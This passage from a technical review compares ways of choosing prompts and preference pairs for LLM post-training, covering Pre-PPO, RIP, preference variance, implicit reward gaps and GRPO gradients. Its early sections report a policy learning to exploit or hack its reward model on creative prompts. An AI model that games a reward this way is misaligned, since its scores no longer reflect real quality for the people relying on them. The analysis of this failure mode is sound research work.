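The experiments lacked an important control, a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, so some of the gain could have come from having 500,000 fresh prompts of any kind. The poor results with 20%, 50% and all of the new prompts make this less likely, but they don't rule it out, because those runs also changed the balance between new and old data.

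It is also doubtful that difficulty made the selected prompts useful. Shen and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how much they differed by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The prompts that Pre-PPO excluded tended to have very different responses in creative writing and role play, but similar ones in mathematics and logic. Putting the excluded mathematics and logic prompts back slightly improved overall performance. The filter therefore seems to have helped by removing creative prompts on which the policy could easily raise its score. For that purpose, a low mean reward only has to identify prompts that the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit.

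Changes in response entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's responses are, fit this account. Entropy normally falls throughout this kind of training. With the new method, it stayed higher than in the baseline for creative writing and role play but was lower for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. These runs also put mathematics and coding prompts first, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to selection. The human evaluation, in which the combined method scored 67.6 and the baseline 64.4, has the same limitation.

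A related ByteDance model used a different measure. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes removing prompts without a checkable answer if their reward had risen by more than a threshold during an earlier model's reinforcement learning, or if their scores varied little. The developers suspected that such prompts were too simple or already common in the data. In their experiments, optimising them too far narrowed the range of responses the policy explored and hurt performance. The rise is the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt offset cancels. This makes it a better measure than the level, at least if the reward model stays the same. But measuring it requires a full training run beforehand, and a large rise could mean either that the policy has mastered the prompt or that it has learned to hack it.

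### Removing the lowest-scoring prompts

Xiao and colleagues trained with DPO, building each preference pair from the best and worst of five sampled responses. They compared training on the hardest quarter of the prompts with training on an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The results below are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates are corrected for length because judges tend to favour long answers.

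| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts (average of three draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved all three models, but they were less useful than the easier ones for Tulu and Mistral, and about equally useful for Llama. Tulu's results also rose steadily from the hardest quarter of prompts to the easiest. Length may explain some of the difference, since Tulu's answers were about 40% longer after training on the easier prompts. Without the length correction, the gap widens to 18.8% for the hard prompts against 32.1% for the easier ones.

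Hard prompts did no good in tests with a fixed number of prompts, and adding them to all the others did not help either. Tulu and Mistral both did slightly better when Xiao and colleagues left the hardest quarter out of the full set.

Xiao and colleagues then tried three ways to make the hard prompts useful, but none raised Tulu's win rate above the 34.4% it reached with the full data set in random order. Training from easy prompts to hard ones gave 33.8%. Choosing the best of 20 responses instead of five for the hardest prompts gave 33.6% and 33.2% in two settings. Taking the chosen responses from a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gave 34.4% in one setting and 26.1% in the other. They conclude that poor chosen responses are not the problem and that the policy lacks the capacity to learn from these prompts. The 20-sample result supports this conclusion, but the 70B result is harder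 to interpret, because text from another model may be difficult to learn from if the policy would rarely write it.

Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts did help. On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu's win rate rose to 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%, and Mistral's rose to 31.4% from 29.2% on the full data. These gains are probably overstated, because 30% was the best of several fractions that Xiao and colleagues tried on the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark, the gains over the full data were smaller, from 38.8% to 40.1% for Tulu and from 21.2% to 23.1% for Mistral. Another version of the paper reports that removing about half the prompts, rather than 70%, worked best for Mistral, so the best fraction is uncertain.

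An earlier experiment found little difference between favouring prompts with a high mean reward and favouring those with a low one. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) describes a method that picks promising prompts, has a language model rewrite them into new ones, and trains on the result. In a test with DPO and a nine-billion-parameter policy, favouring a high mean reward gave a win rate of 58.5% on Arena-Hard, favouring a low mean gave 56.7%, and picking uniformly gave 57.5%. On the two other benchmarks, high and low were nearly tied. The method's default rule, based on the gap between the best and worst responses, reached 60.1% on Arena-Hard. The small differences between high and low suggest that mean reward is not a strong guide to what a policy can learn.

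### Difficulty as validation loss

Another way to measure difficulty is to check whether a model trained on similar data gets the example right. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a set of preference pairs in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's DPO loss on the pairs in the other half. The loss is 0.13 when the model's implied score for the chosen response is two points higher than for the rejected one, and 2.13 when it is two points lower. They did this for three different splits, training six models in total, and averaged the three losses for each pair.

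The measure closely follows the order in which models learn. For 300 test pairs, Gao and colleagues recorded the training step after which the chosen response kept a lead of at least 0.4 over the rejected one. The order was very consistent across 40 runs with different models and training subsets, so some pairs do seem to be harder than others regardless of the run. The order's correlation with validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93 for each of four models.

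Hard pairs also lowered the models' scores on AlpacaEval 2. On a version of UltraFeedback, training on the easiest half rather than all the data raised the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral model from 15.1% to 27.1%, and that of a Llama 3 model from 18.2% to 24.9%. But the Mistral model got worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it scored 40.7 before DPO, 30.4 after DPO on all the data, and 14.5 after DPO on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematics examples and partly to the model giving correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the data raised the score to 28.6, and a larger Gemma model scored about the same with either training set.

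Wrong labels could explain some of the high losses, since a pair with its labels reversed would have a high loss however simple the prompt. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and the decline in performance remained. This rules out reversed labels in most of those pairs, but some could still be wrong, because flipping corrects the wrong labels and spoils the right ones. Two of the three highest-loss examples in the paper have wrong labels. One asks for punctuation in a short sentence, and the "preferred" answer adds a travel essay. Examples near the point where performance started to fall look more like difficult tasks, and include a sum with a 15-digit number and a translation from Japanese to Filipino.

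Gao and colleagues found that reward model scores didn't reliably distinguish easy, medium and difficult pairs. They compared the pairs on the score of the chosen response alone and on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, which is a rival definition of difficulty. In difficult pairs, the chosen response tended to score below the rejected one, but the groups overlapped heavily on both measures. Ratings from GPT-4 and response length were no better. A small gap isn't necessarily a reason to drop a pair either. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that such pairs did worse under ordinary DPO but argues that they are useful with different training.

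Gao and colleagues didn't test the mean reward of several sampled responses. Still, their weak result for the chosen response's score makes it doubtful that their difficult examples are the same as those of Xiao and colleagues. Both papers found that removing "difficult" data helps DPO, but this doubt makes their agreement weaker evidence of replication.

### What might explain the disagreement

Pre-PPO and the DPO experiments got opposite results, but they differ in too many ways for any single comparison to explain why. Direct evidence supports some of the possible explanations, but others are still conjecture.

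The most plausible conjecture concerns Pre-PPO's score, which compares a response with a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this score would depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so any offset shared by all responses to a prompt would cancel. Suppose the policy's response to a garbled prompt scores −2.0 and the reference scores −1.8, because nobody can answer it well. For a hard but clear prompt, the policy scores −1.0 and the reference 1.0. By absolute score, the garbled prompt looks harder. But the policy has a 45% chance of beating the reference on the garbled prompt and a 12% chance on the hard one, so a rule that keeps low scores would select the hard prompt over the garbled one. Subtracting reference scores made selection worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were looking for highly rated responses, because it removed real information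 about quality. Subtracting them may help when the aim is to find prompts with room for improvement.

The scores also come from different points in training. Xiao and colleagues scored responses from the starting model, which had not yet trained against their reward model. The Pre-PPO scores come from a run in which the policy had already learned to exploit the scorer, so a high mean often reflected hacking. Dropping high-scoring prompts would then be sensible in the Pre-PPO setting but wasteful in Xiao and colleagues' setting. None of these studies scored one pool both ways and trained on each selection, although the experiment would be fairly simple. It would also be relevant to current practice, since *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that compares responses with a fixed reference for tasks that have no verifier.

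The choice between PPO and DPO could matter too. PPO draws new responses throughout training, so a policy that starts badly on a prompt may later find a good answer and learn from it. DPO as used here has one fixed pair per prompt, so if the best of five responses is poor, training still pushes the policy towards it. If this were the full explanation, better chosen responses should have helped, but using the best of 20 didn't. Gao and colleagues say they validated their principle only for DPO. Xiao and colleagues expect theirs to hold for other methods but leave the test to future work. This explanation also remains conjecture until someone trains on the same split of prompts with both algorithms.

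Hard prompts can be the best ones for training when a verifier can check the answers. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on reasoning tasks with GRPO. The hardest 10% of examples, those the starting model failed most often, gave gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones. A harsh scorer isn't an issue when difficulty is measured by pass rate, and hard examples keep producing the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs. This study can't explain Pre-PPO by itself, because its algorithm and tasks also differ from those of the DPO experiments.

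Hard prompts carry some risk even with a verifier. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that, in training on single examples, the policy reached a high reward on the hard example only after drifting much further from its starting point than it did on the easy and medium ones. A rare success on a hard problem may be a lucky guess or a shortcut, and training then reinforces whatever produced it.

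Shen and colleagues' own results suggest that the type of feedback matters more than difficulty. Test scores on tasks with verifiers improved throughout their training runs. When the reward model had a correct answer to compare against, scores improved until about step 2,800. When it had only the best earlier response, they improved until about step 2,100. Together with the small gain from restoring easy mathematics and logic prompts, this is partial evidence that dropping high-scoring prompts helps mainly where no ground truth exists, but it comes from one company's reward system.

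The strength of the model is the explanation with the most direct support, although only within DPO. Gao and colleagues trained models of three sizes on examples ordered from easy to hard. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the model with three billion parameters, 71% for seven billion and 81% for 14 billion. The Llama result in the table above also supports this explanation, and it shows that size isn't the only factor, since Tulu and Llama both have eight billion parameters but their developers trained them differently.

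In the DPO experiments, the disadvantage of hard prompts shrank with model size, but none of the models learned more from hard prompts than from easy ones. It is therefore an extrapolation to say that ByteDance's models, with 25 and 150 billion parameters, were strong enough to learn more from hard prompts.

If difficulty depends on the model, the ranking should ideally come from the policy that will train on the prompts. Gao and colleagues found that a seven-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a ranking from a three-billion-parameter model than with its own. This loss may be acceptable when scoring takes a lot of compute. Shen and colleagues selected prompts with only their 25-billion-parameter model, and their 150-billion-parameter model still improved.

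## Reward gaps and preference variance in training on preference pairs

Rules that use score differences avoid the prompt offset, the main weakness of the mean reward, but researchers disagree about whether to keep prompts with large or small differences. Yu and colleagues at Meta drop prompts with a wide score gap between the best and worst responses, because they expect unclear questions to draw erratic answers. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, keep prompts whose scores vary widely, because they expect a model to learn little from responses that are all about equally good. Both groups trained with DPO and report better models.

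"Easy" has different meanings for pairs and prompts. Papers on preference pairs usually call a pair easy when the reward gap is wide, since the better response is obvious, and hard when the gap is narrow. A prompt is easy when its mean reward is high. In the running example, prompt A is easy for the policy, with a mean reward of 0.90, but its best and worst responses are only 0.04 apart, so they make a hard pair.

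### RIP and the case against wide gaps

The Meta method, RIP (short for "Rejecting Instruction Preferences"), starts from two hypotheses. Unclear or contradictory prompts should draw worse responses, and they should also draw more varied ones, because the model has to guess what the user wants. Yu and colleagues therefore compute three measures for each prompt from the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$:

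$$m_1 = r(x,y_l), \qquad m_2 = \text{length of } y_l, \qquad m_3 = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

They keep a prompt if the rejected response is long enough, scores high enough, and doesn't score too far below the chosen one. The rejected response's score still includes the prompt offset, but its length and the gap between the two scores don't.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 WildChat prompts. The reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed the pair. Yu and colleagues tried cut-offs at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each measure. The best combination put all three at the median, which meant a rejected score of at least 0.126 and a gap of at most 0.042. (An appendix table gives the gap condition the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

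This kept 4,538 prompts, or 23%. Filtering on three unrelated measures would have kept only an eighth, so these measures overlap a good deal. The overlap comes partly from how they are defined, since a higher worst score also narrows the gap.

The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench, a benchmark of difficult questions from real users.

| Model and training prompts | Number of prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
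|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before DPO | – | 20.9% | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| Llama 8B, WildChat, unfiltered | 20,000 | 48.4% | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B, WildChat, RIP | 4,538 | 57.8% | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer2, unfiltered | 10,161 | 25.2% | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer2, RIP | 5,081 | 34.6% | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 70B, before DPO | – | 38.9% | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama 70B, WildChat, unfiltered | 40,000 | 54.3% | 70.5 | 55.3 |
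| Llama 70B, WildChat, RIP | 17,725 | 67.7% | 82.9 | 58.8 |

These gains are large for a filter. The smaller training set doesn't explain them, since unfiltered WildChat prompts did worse at every size Yu and colleagues tried, and enlarging the filtered set to 20,000 prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 result only slightly, to 58.5%. Longer answers don't explain the gain on WildChat either, because the model trained on the filtered prompts wrote slightly shorter answers than the one trained on all the prompts. The 70B experiment reused the cut-offs from the 8B model, with 32 responses per prompt.

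Most rival filters lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result compared with the unfiltered data. Selecting prompts by direct ratings from a much larger Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, gave 45.5% or 47.4%, depending on the rating scale. Selecting for diversity of topic tags gave 40.1%, and IFD, the instruction-tuning measure described earlier, gave 47.6%. The only rival to raise the result, to 49.0%, kept prompts whose chosen and rejected responses shared many words.

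RIP's advantage was much smaller on Arena-Hard, where it scored 43.1, compared with 42.6 for the word-overlap filter and 42.0 for one version of the 405B judge. The confidence intervals on these scores extend about two points either way.

### The rejected response does most of the work

Most of RIP's success comes from filtering on the score and length of the rejected response, so it is not strong evidence against wide gaps. Selecting on these two measures alone kept 6,762 WildChat prompts and gave a win rate of 57.1%, and adding the gap raised the win rate by only 0.7 points. On HelpSteer2, the best filter used only the length of the rejected response, without the gap or the human ratings.

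The gap is also poor at finding bad prompts. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the 20,000 WildChat prompts, and it judged 31.6% to be of low quality. Among the prompts that passed each filter, that share was:

| Filter | Low-quality prompts remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 31.6% |
| Small gap | 26.5% |
| Long rejected response | 14.5% |
| High-scoring rejected response | 7.9% |
| All three | 0.0% |

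A garbled prompt often has a narrow reward gap because the responses to it are all equally bad. Yu and colleagues found that many of the prompts with wide gaps were coding and other technical questions, and were not necessarily poor. They suggest that responses to these prompts vary more because the prompts lack detail.

Still, the gap had some effect by itself. On a validation set, the average ArmoRM score was 0.1831 after training on all the prompts, 0.1854 with only the half with the narrowest gaps, and 0.1799 with only the half with the widest. Filtering on the rejected response's score gave 0.1880 at best, and filtering on all three measures together gave 0.1898. This test is less independent than the benchmarks, because the reward model that selected the prompts also scored the results.

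In the same test, keeping the half of the prompts with the highest mean reward gave 0.1849, so the worst response's reward was a better guide for selecting prompts than the mean.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the problem was pairing the best of 64 responses with the worst, rather than the prompts. They kept all the prompts but used a response from the 25th percentile of scores as the rejected one, which narrows the reward gap and improves the rejected response. The AlpacaEval 2 result was 48.2%, practically the same as before, so RIP's gain seems to come from the choice of prompts.

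### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues measure how far a model's preferences differ across pairs of responses to one prompt. Let $p(x;y_1,y_2) = \sigma(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2))$ be the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ according to the policy's implied DPO scores $s$. The preference variance is

$$\text{PVar}(x) = \text{Var}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(x;y_1,y_2)\,\big]$$

Swapping the two responses turns $p$ into $1-p$, so the average of $p$ is always ½. The preference variance is therefore the average squared distance of $p$ from ½, and it can't exceed 0.25.

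The implied scores change throughout training, so Guo and colleagues estimate the quantity with a separate reward model. They sample $n$ responses from the starting model, score them as $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The average covers ten pairs, formed from five responses. A pair with equal scores contributes 0. A difference of one point contributes 0.053, two points 0.145, four points 0.232 and eight points 0.2497, so widening the gap beyond about four points adds little.

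This ceiling is the main difference from ordinary reward variance. Guo and colleagues also argue for their measure on the grounds that responses with very similar rewards could have a high reward variance, but that is impossible by definition.

The paper's example of a prompt with low preference variance asks the model whether it is an AI assistant, and the model gives much the same answer every time. A question about how to hack a computer has high variance because the model sometimes refuses and sometimes gives harmful instructions. RIP removes nearly all unsafe prompts, so it would probably drop this one.

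### What the gradient bound assumes

The theoretical argument for preference variance is an upper limit on the gradient, the vector that determines how each training step changes the model. For a prompt $x$, Guo and colleagues state that

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le C(x)\,\text{PVar}(x)^{1/3}$$

where $C(x)$ depends on $\beta$, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. The proof picks a threshold $c$ and divides the pairs into two groups. Pairs with $p$ within $c$ of ½ contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs make up at most a share $\text{PVar}/c^2$ of the total, so their contribution is at most proportional to that. The sum $c + \text{PVar}/c^2$ is smallest at $c = (2\,\text{PVar})^{1/3}$, which is where the one-third power comes from.

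Even if we accept the bound as stated, it is fairly weak. Cutting the preference variance to an eighth only halves the limit on the gradient's size. Low variance does imply a small gradient, but because the bound is only an upper limit, the gradient can also be small when variance is high.

A more serious problem appears at the start of training. The policy and the reference model are then identical, so every implied score is zero, every $p$ is ½, and the policy's preference variance is zero for every prompt. According to the bound, the gradient is zero too, and DPO could never begin. In practice it begins without difficulty. With a labelled pair, the first step is proportional to

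$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

which is generally not zero.

The explanation is that the proof draws both $y_w$ and $y_l$ independently from the policy, regardless of which response is better. This is equivalent to choosing the winner by coin toss, so contributions to the gradient cancel on average and the expected gradient is zero at the start of training. The theorem doesn't cover actual preference data, where people, judges or reward models choose the winner.

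A similar result does hold at the start of training if the labels are random draws from the reward model's own probabilities. Write $q = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ for the probability that $y_1$ wins, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The average step is then proportional to

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q - \tfrac{1}{2})(g_1 - g_2)\big]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most $\beta\sqrt{\text{Var}(q)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g_1-g_2\|^2}$. Here $\text{Var}(q)$ is the preference variance according to the reward model, the quantity Guo and colleagues estimate in practice.

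But their main experiments label the pairs differently, always marking the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, even if they are only 0.01 points apart. DPO gives that pair the same initial weight as any other, so a narrow spread doesn't guarantee a small step. It does make the step more likely to go in an arbitrary direction. That is a reasonable argument for avoiding prompts with narrow spreads, but it is different from the theorem's argument.

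A second theorem by Guo and colleagues replaces the policy's preference variance with an estimate from the reward model, plus an error term. One part of the error is twice the largest difference between the policy's implied scores and the reward model's scores. The implied scores are all zero at the start of training, so if the reward model's scores for a prompt span one point, this part alone is at least 1, which is four times the highest possible preference variance (0.25).

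### Results for preference variance

The experiments can still support the rule even if the theorem doesn't. Guo and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and trained on the half with the highest preference variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Policy and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
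|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The paper gives standard errors of 1–2 points and reports no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the 1.3-point lead for Llama on UltraFeedback could easily be due to chance. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since the top half beat the random half in all four rows, and again in all four when Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller $\beta$. In those further runs, the bottom half did about as well as the random half. High variance may help a little, but there is no sign that low-variance prompts do harm.

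Guo and colleagues also compared their rule with selecting the half of the prompts with the widest reward gaps. They used two other data sets and reward models of three sizes. Selecting by preference variance did better in all six combinations, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. They say the advantage was greatest with the smallest and least reliable reward model, but in their results it was greatest with the medium-sized one.

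Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, using the data set's original labels, and got a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% when training on all the prompts. They present this as a way to save on human annotation, but *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes UltraFeedback's annotations as the work of GPT-4. The experiment therefore shows a possible saving on calls to a judge model. It doesn't show whether selecting prompts by preference variance would work with human labels, which may be inconsistent in different ways.

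The experiment also had no run with a random 10%, so it can't show how much of the result depends on preference variance. Another 2025 paper included that control, and its results suggest that the omission matters.

### Selecting small implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, prefer narrow gaps, but they measure them in another way. They take a model that has already been through DPO, together with the version from before DPO, and compute the implied score $s$ of each response in an existing data set. The implicit reward gap is

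$$\Delta = s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$$

The method ranks the pairs from the smallest gap to the largest and keeps the first 10%. It needs no new responses, only the probabilities that the two models assign to existing text. On one data set, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on all the pairs.

Qi and colleagues also argue from gradients. DPO scales each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. This weight is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.12 when it is two points, so a pair contributes little to training if the policy already strongly favours the right response. The argument is sound for gaps measured on the policy being trained. But they measure the gaps on a different model, and their policy starts with an implicit gap of zero on every pair, so all pairs have equal weight at the start.

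A gap is negative when the selecting model gives a higher score to the response labelled as worse. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, but their method ranks pairs by the signed gap and so selects the most negative first. Djuhera and colleagues found that a reward model agreed with the labels on only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback and three similar data sets. If the selecting model also disagreed with the labels on about 20–30% of pairs, every pair in the selected 10% would have a negative gap. These pairs might usefully correct the selecting model, or their labels might be wrong.

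The results were nevertheless positive. With Tulu-3-8B-SFT as the policy, the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Data set | Smallest implicit gaps (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected 10% beat a random 10% by a modest but consistent margin of about one point. A random 10% came within 1.3 points of the full data on three data sets and beat it on the fourth (last two columns). So when a selected 10% matches the full set, this may be mostly because DPO didn't need the other 90%.

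Qi and colleagues also tested the method of Gao and colleagues, who had found that dropping difficult pairs helps. It did no better than random selection on any of the four data sets. This doesn't cleanly refute the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues got their best results when they kept half the data or more. The method tested may also have been different. Qi and colleagues describe it as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, but Gao and colleagues used a rule based on validation loss.

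### Wide gaps and reliable labels

Other researchers favour wide gaps because the labels on those pairs are more reliable. If the better response has a 55% chance of winning a comparison, a single label will be wrong 45% of the time, compared with 5% of the time if it has a 95% chance. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, tested this by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot responses, 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the narrowest reward gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest.

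Lin and colleagues then trained a Llama 2 model with DPO on different shares of the data, keeping the pairs with the widest gaps. Against the preferred responses in the test set, the model won 73.6% of comparisons when they kept 60% of the pairs, and 66.8% when they kept all of them. The 60% share was the best of several they tried, so its result somewhat overstates the benefit. Reward models trained on the pairs with the narrowest gaps did worse than chance. *Less is More* (2025) also recommends wide margins to protect against noise, and combines several sources of reward so that the selection doesn't depend on one reward model's errors.

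If noisy labels fully explained the advantage of wide gaps, that advantage should disappear once the labels are correct. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tests roughly this. The paper assumes an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth, and compares wide-gap and narrow-gap pairs for training reward models and for training policies with DPO and GRPO.

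Easier, wide-gap pairs consistently gave better results, particularly with smaller base models, even when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full set, with a fifth of the compute. These results are the most direct evidence on the dispute because the accuracy of the scores is not in question. In ordinary selection, though, a very wide gap may be partly due to reward model error.

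### The rules applied to the four prompts

The running example shows how much these rules differ. The pair is again the best and worst of the four sampled responses, and each score-based rule uses the median across the four prompts as its cut-off.

| Prompt | Rejected score | Reward gap | Preference variance | Preference variance, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (routine) | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
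| B (mixed results) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.211 |
| C (garbled) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.036 |
| D (specialist) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.060 |

RIP keeps only A, provided that its rejected response is long enough. D passes on the rejected score, but its gap is too wide. C, the garbled prompt, has a narrow enough gap but fails on the rejected score, so a rule that checked only for narrow gaps would mistakenly keep it along with A.

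Preference variance keeps B and D, and so does selecting for wide gaps. RIP and preference variance therefore share no prompts. The implicit-gap rule needs probabilities from a second model, which the example doesn't include. If the implicit gaps equalled the reward gaps, the rule would keep A and C. But if someone had labelled B's pair the wrong way round, B's gap would be −0.8 and B would rank first.

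The scale of the reward model's scores also matters, as the last column shows. When scores differ by less than a point, preference variance is almost proportional to ordinary reward variance, and B's is about 19 times D's. Multiplying every score by ten brings B close to the ceiling of 0.25, and the ratio falls to 3.5. The order stays the same here, but that isn't guaranteed. ArmoRM's scores fall in such a narrow range, with a median gap of 0.042 even among 64 responses, that the ceiling wouldn't affect them unless someone rescaled them first.

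### Why the findings conflict

The quality of the prompt pool could explain part of the difference, but not all of it. RIP's main experiments used raw WildChat, where GPT-4 judged nearly a third of the prompts to be poor. UltraFeedback is much cleaner. Djuhera and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it rated more than 75% of UltraFeedback's prompts as good or excellent. A filter can achieve a lot in a raw pool by removing poor prompts, while in a clean pool it has to find prompts that are especially useful. However, Guo and colleagues got their largest gains on Chatbot Arena, which, like WildChat, consists of real users' conversations.

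The number of sampled responses changes what a reward gap measures. If the policy fails badly on a prompt 3% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 86% with 64 responses and only 14% with five. RIP's gap therefore depends on rare failures, while preference variance with five responses mostly reflects how typical answers differ. RIP still improved the validation score when Yu and colleagues sampled only eight responses, although the gain was smaller (0.0039 instead of 0.0067), so the number of responses can explain only part of the conflict.

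The sigmoid's ceiling has a similar effect. If one prompt's five responses score 0, 0, 0, 0 and −8, and another's score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first prompt has twice the reward gap but lower preference variance (0.100 compared with 0.129). Six of its ten pairs are ties, and the ceiling limits how much the other four can add. A wide-gap rule would therefore favour the first prompt, while selecting by preference variance would favour the second. This may be why preference variance beat the wide-gap rule in Guo and colleagues' experiments, so their results do not support wide gaps as such.

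Nearly all of RIP's benefit came from the quality of the rejected response, so it is not a pure test of narrow gaps. A developer could accept that part of RIP and still prefer a wider spread among prompts whose worst response is decent. However, the validation test in which wide-gap WildChat prompts did worse than narrow-gap ones still conflicts with the oracle study. None of these studies ran RIP and preference variance on the same pool, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the conflict is real.

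The disagreement over implicit gaps may be smaller than it seems. An explicit gap comes from a reward model and indicates how clearly one response is better, while an implicit gap comes from the policy and indicates how much of that difference the policy has already learned. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?* that the two often give contradictory evaluations of the same data, and they propose a measure that combines them. The most useful pair might have a wide explicit gap and a narrow implicit one, meaning that the better response is obvious but the policy doesn't yet favour it. That would be consistent with both Qi and colleagues and Wibisono and colleagues, at least if the implicit gap comes from the policy being trained.

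Finally, the right pairs may depend on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* estimates each pair's effect on validation data and finds that a pair that helps one model can harm another. This fits Wibisono and colleagues' finding that small models benefit most from easy pairs, and Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models can learn from harder examples. But RIP's cut-offs worked on a 70B model without adjustment, so whether a prompt is worth dropping seems to depend partly on the prompt itself.

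## Reward variance in reinforcement learning

The case for keeping prompts with a wide spread of scores is stronger in reinforcement learning than in DPO. DPO pushes the policy towards the chosen response even when its score is only slightly higher, but PPO and GRPO learn from the differences between scores, so they learn nothing when scores are equal. With pass/fail rewards, half of the responses in a training run can belong to groups whose scores are all equal. Learned reward models almost never produce exact ties, so the waste is less obvious. GRPO's rescaling can also turn a trivial difference in score into a full-sized update.

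### Why equal scores give no gradient

PPO and GRPO both try to raise the policy's expected reward. For one prompt $x$, the direction that raises it fastest is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in the policy's parameters that makes response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets how strongly to push in that direction. But probabilities always add up to 1, so the policy can't make every response more likely at once, and the pushes cancel on average:

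$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves $g(x)$ unchanged. If every response scores 0.7, subtracting 0.7 makes all the rewards zero, so the gradient must be zero. The same is true for any common score, so the reward gradient is zero both for prompts the policy always answers perfectly and for prompts it always fails.

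In practice, training averages over a few sampled responses instead of all possible ones. If four responses all score 0.7, their gradients don't cancel exactly, so the update moves the policy in a random direction. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's mean score from each response's score, which makes their contribution zero.

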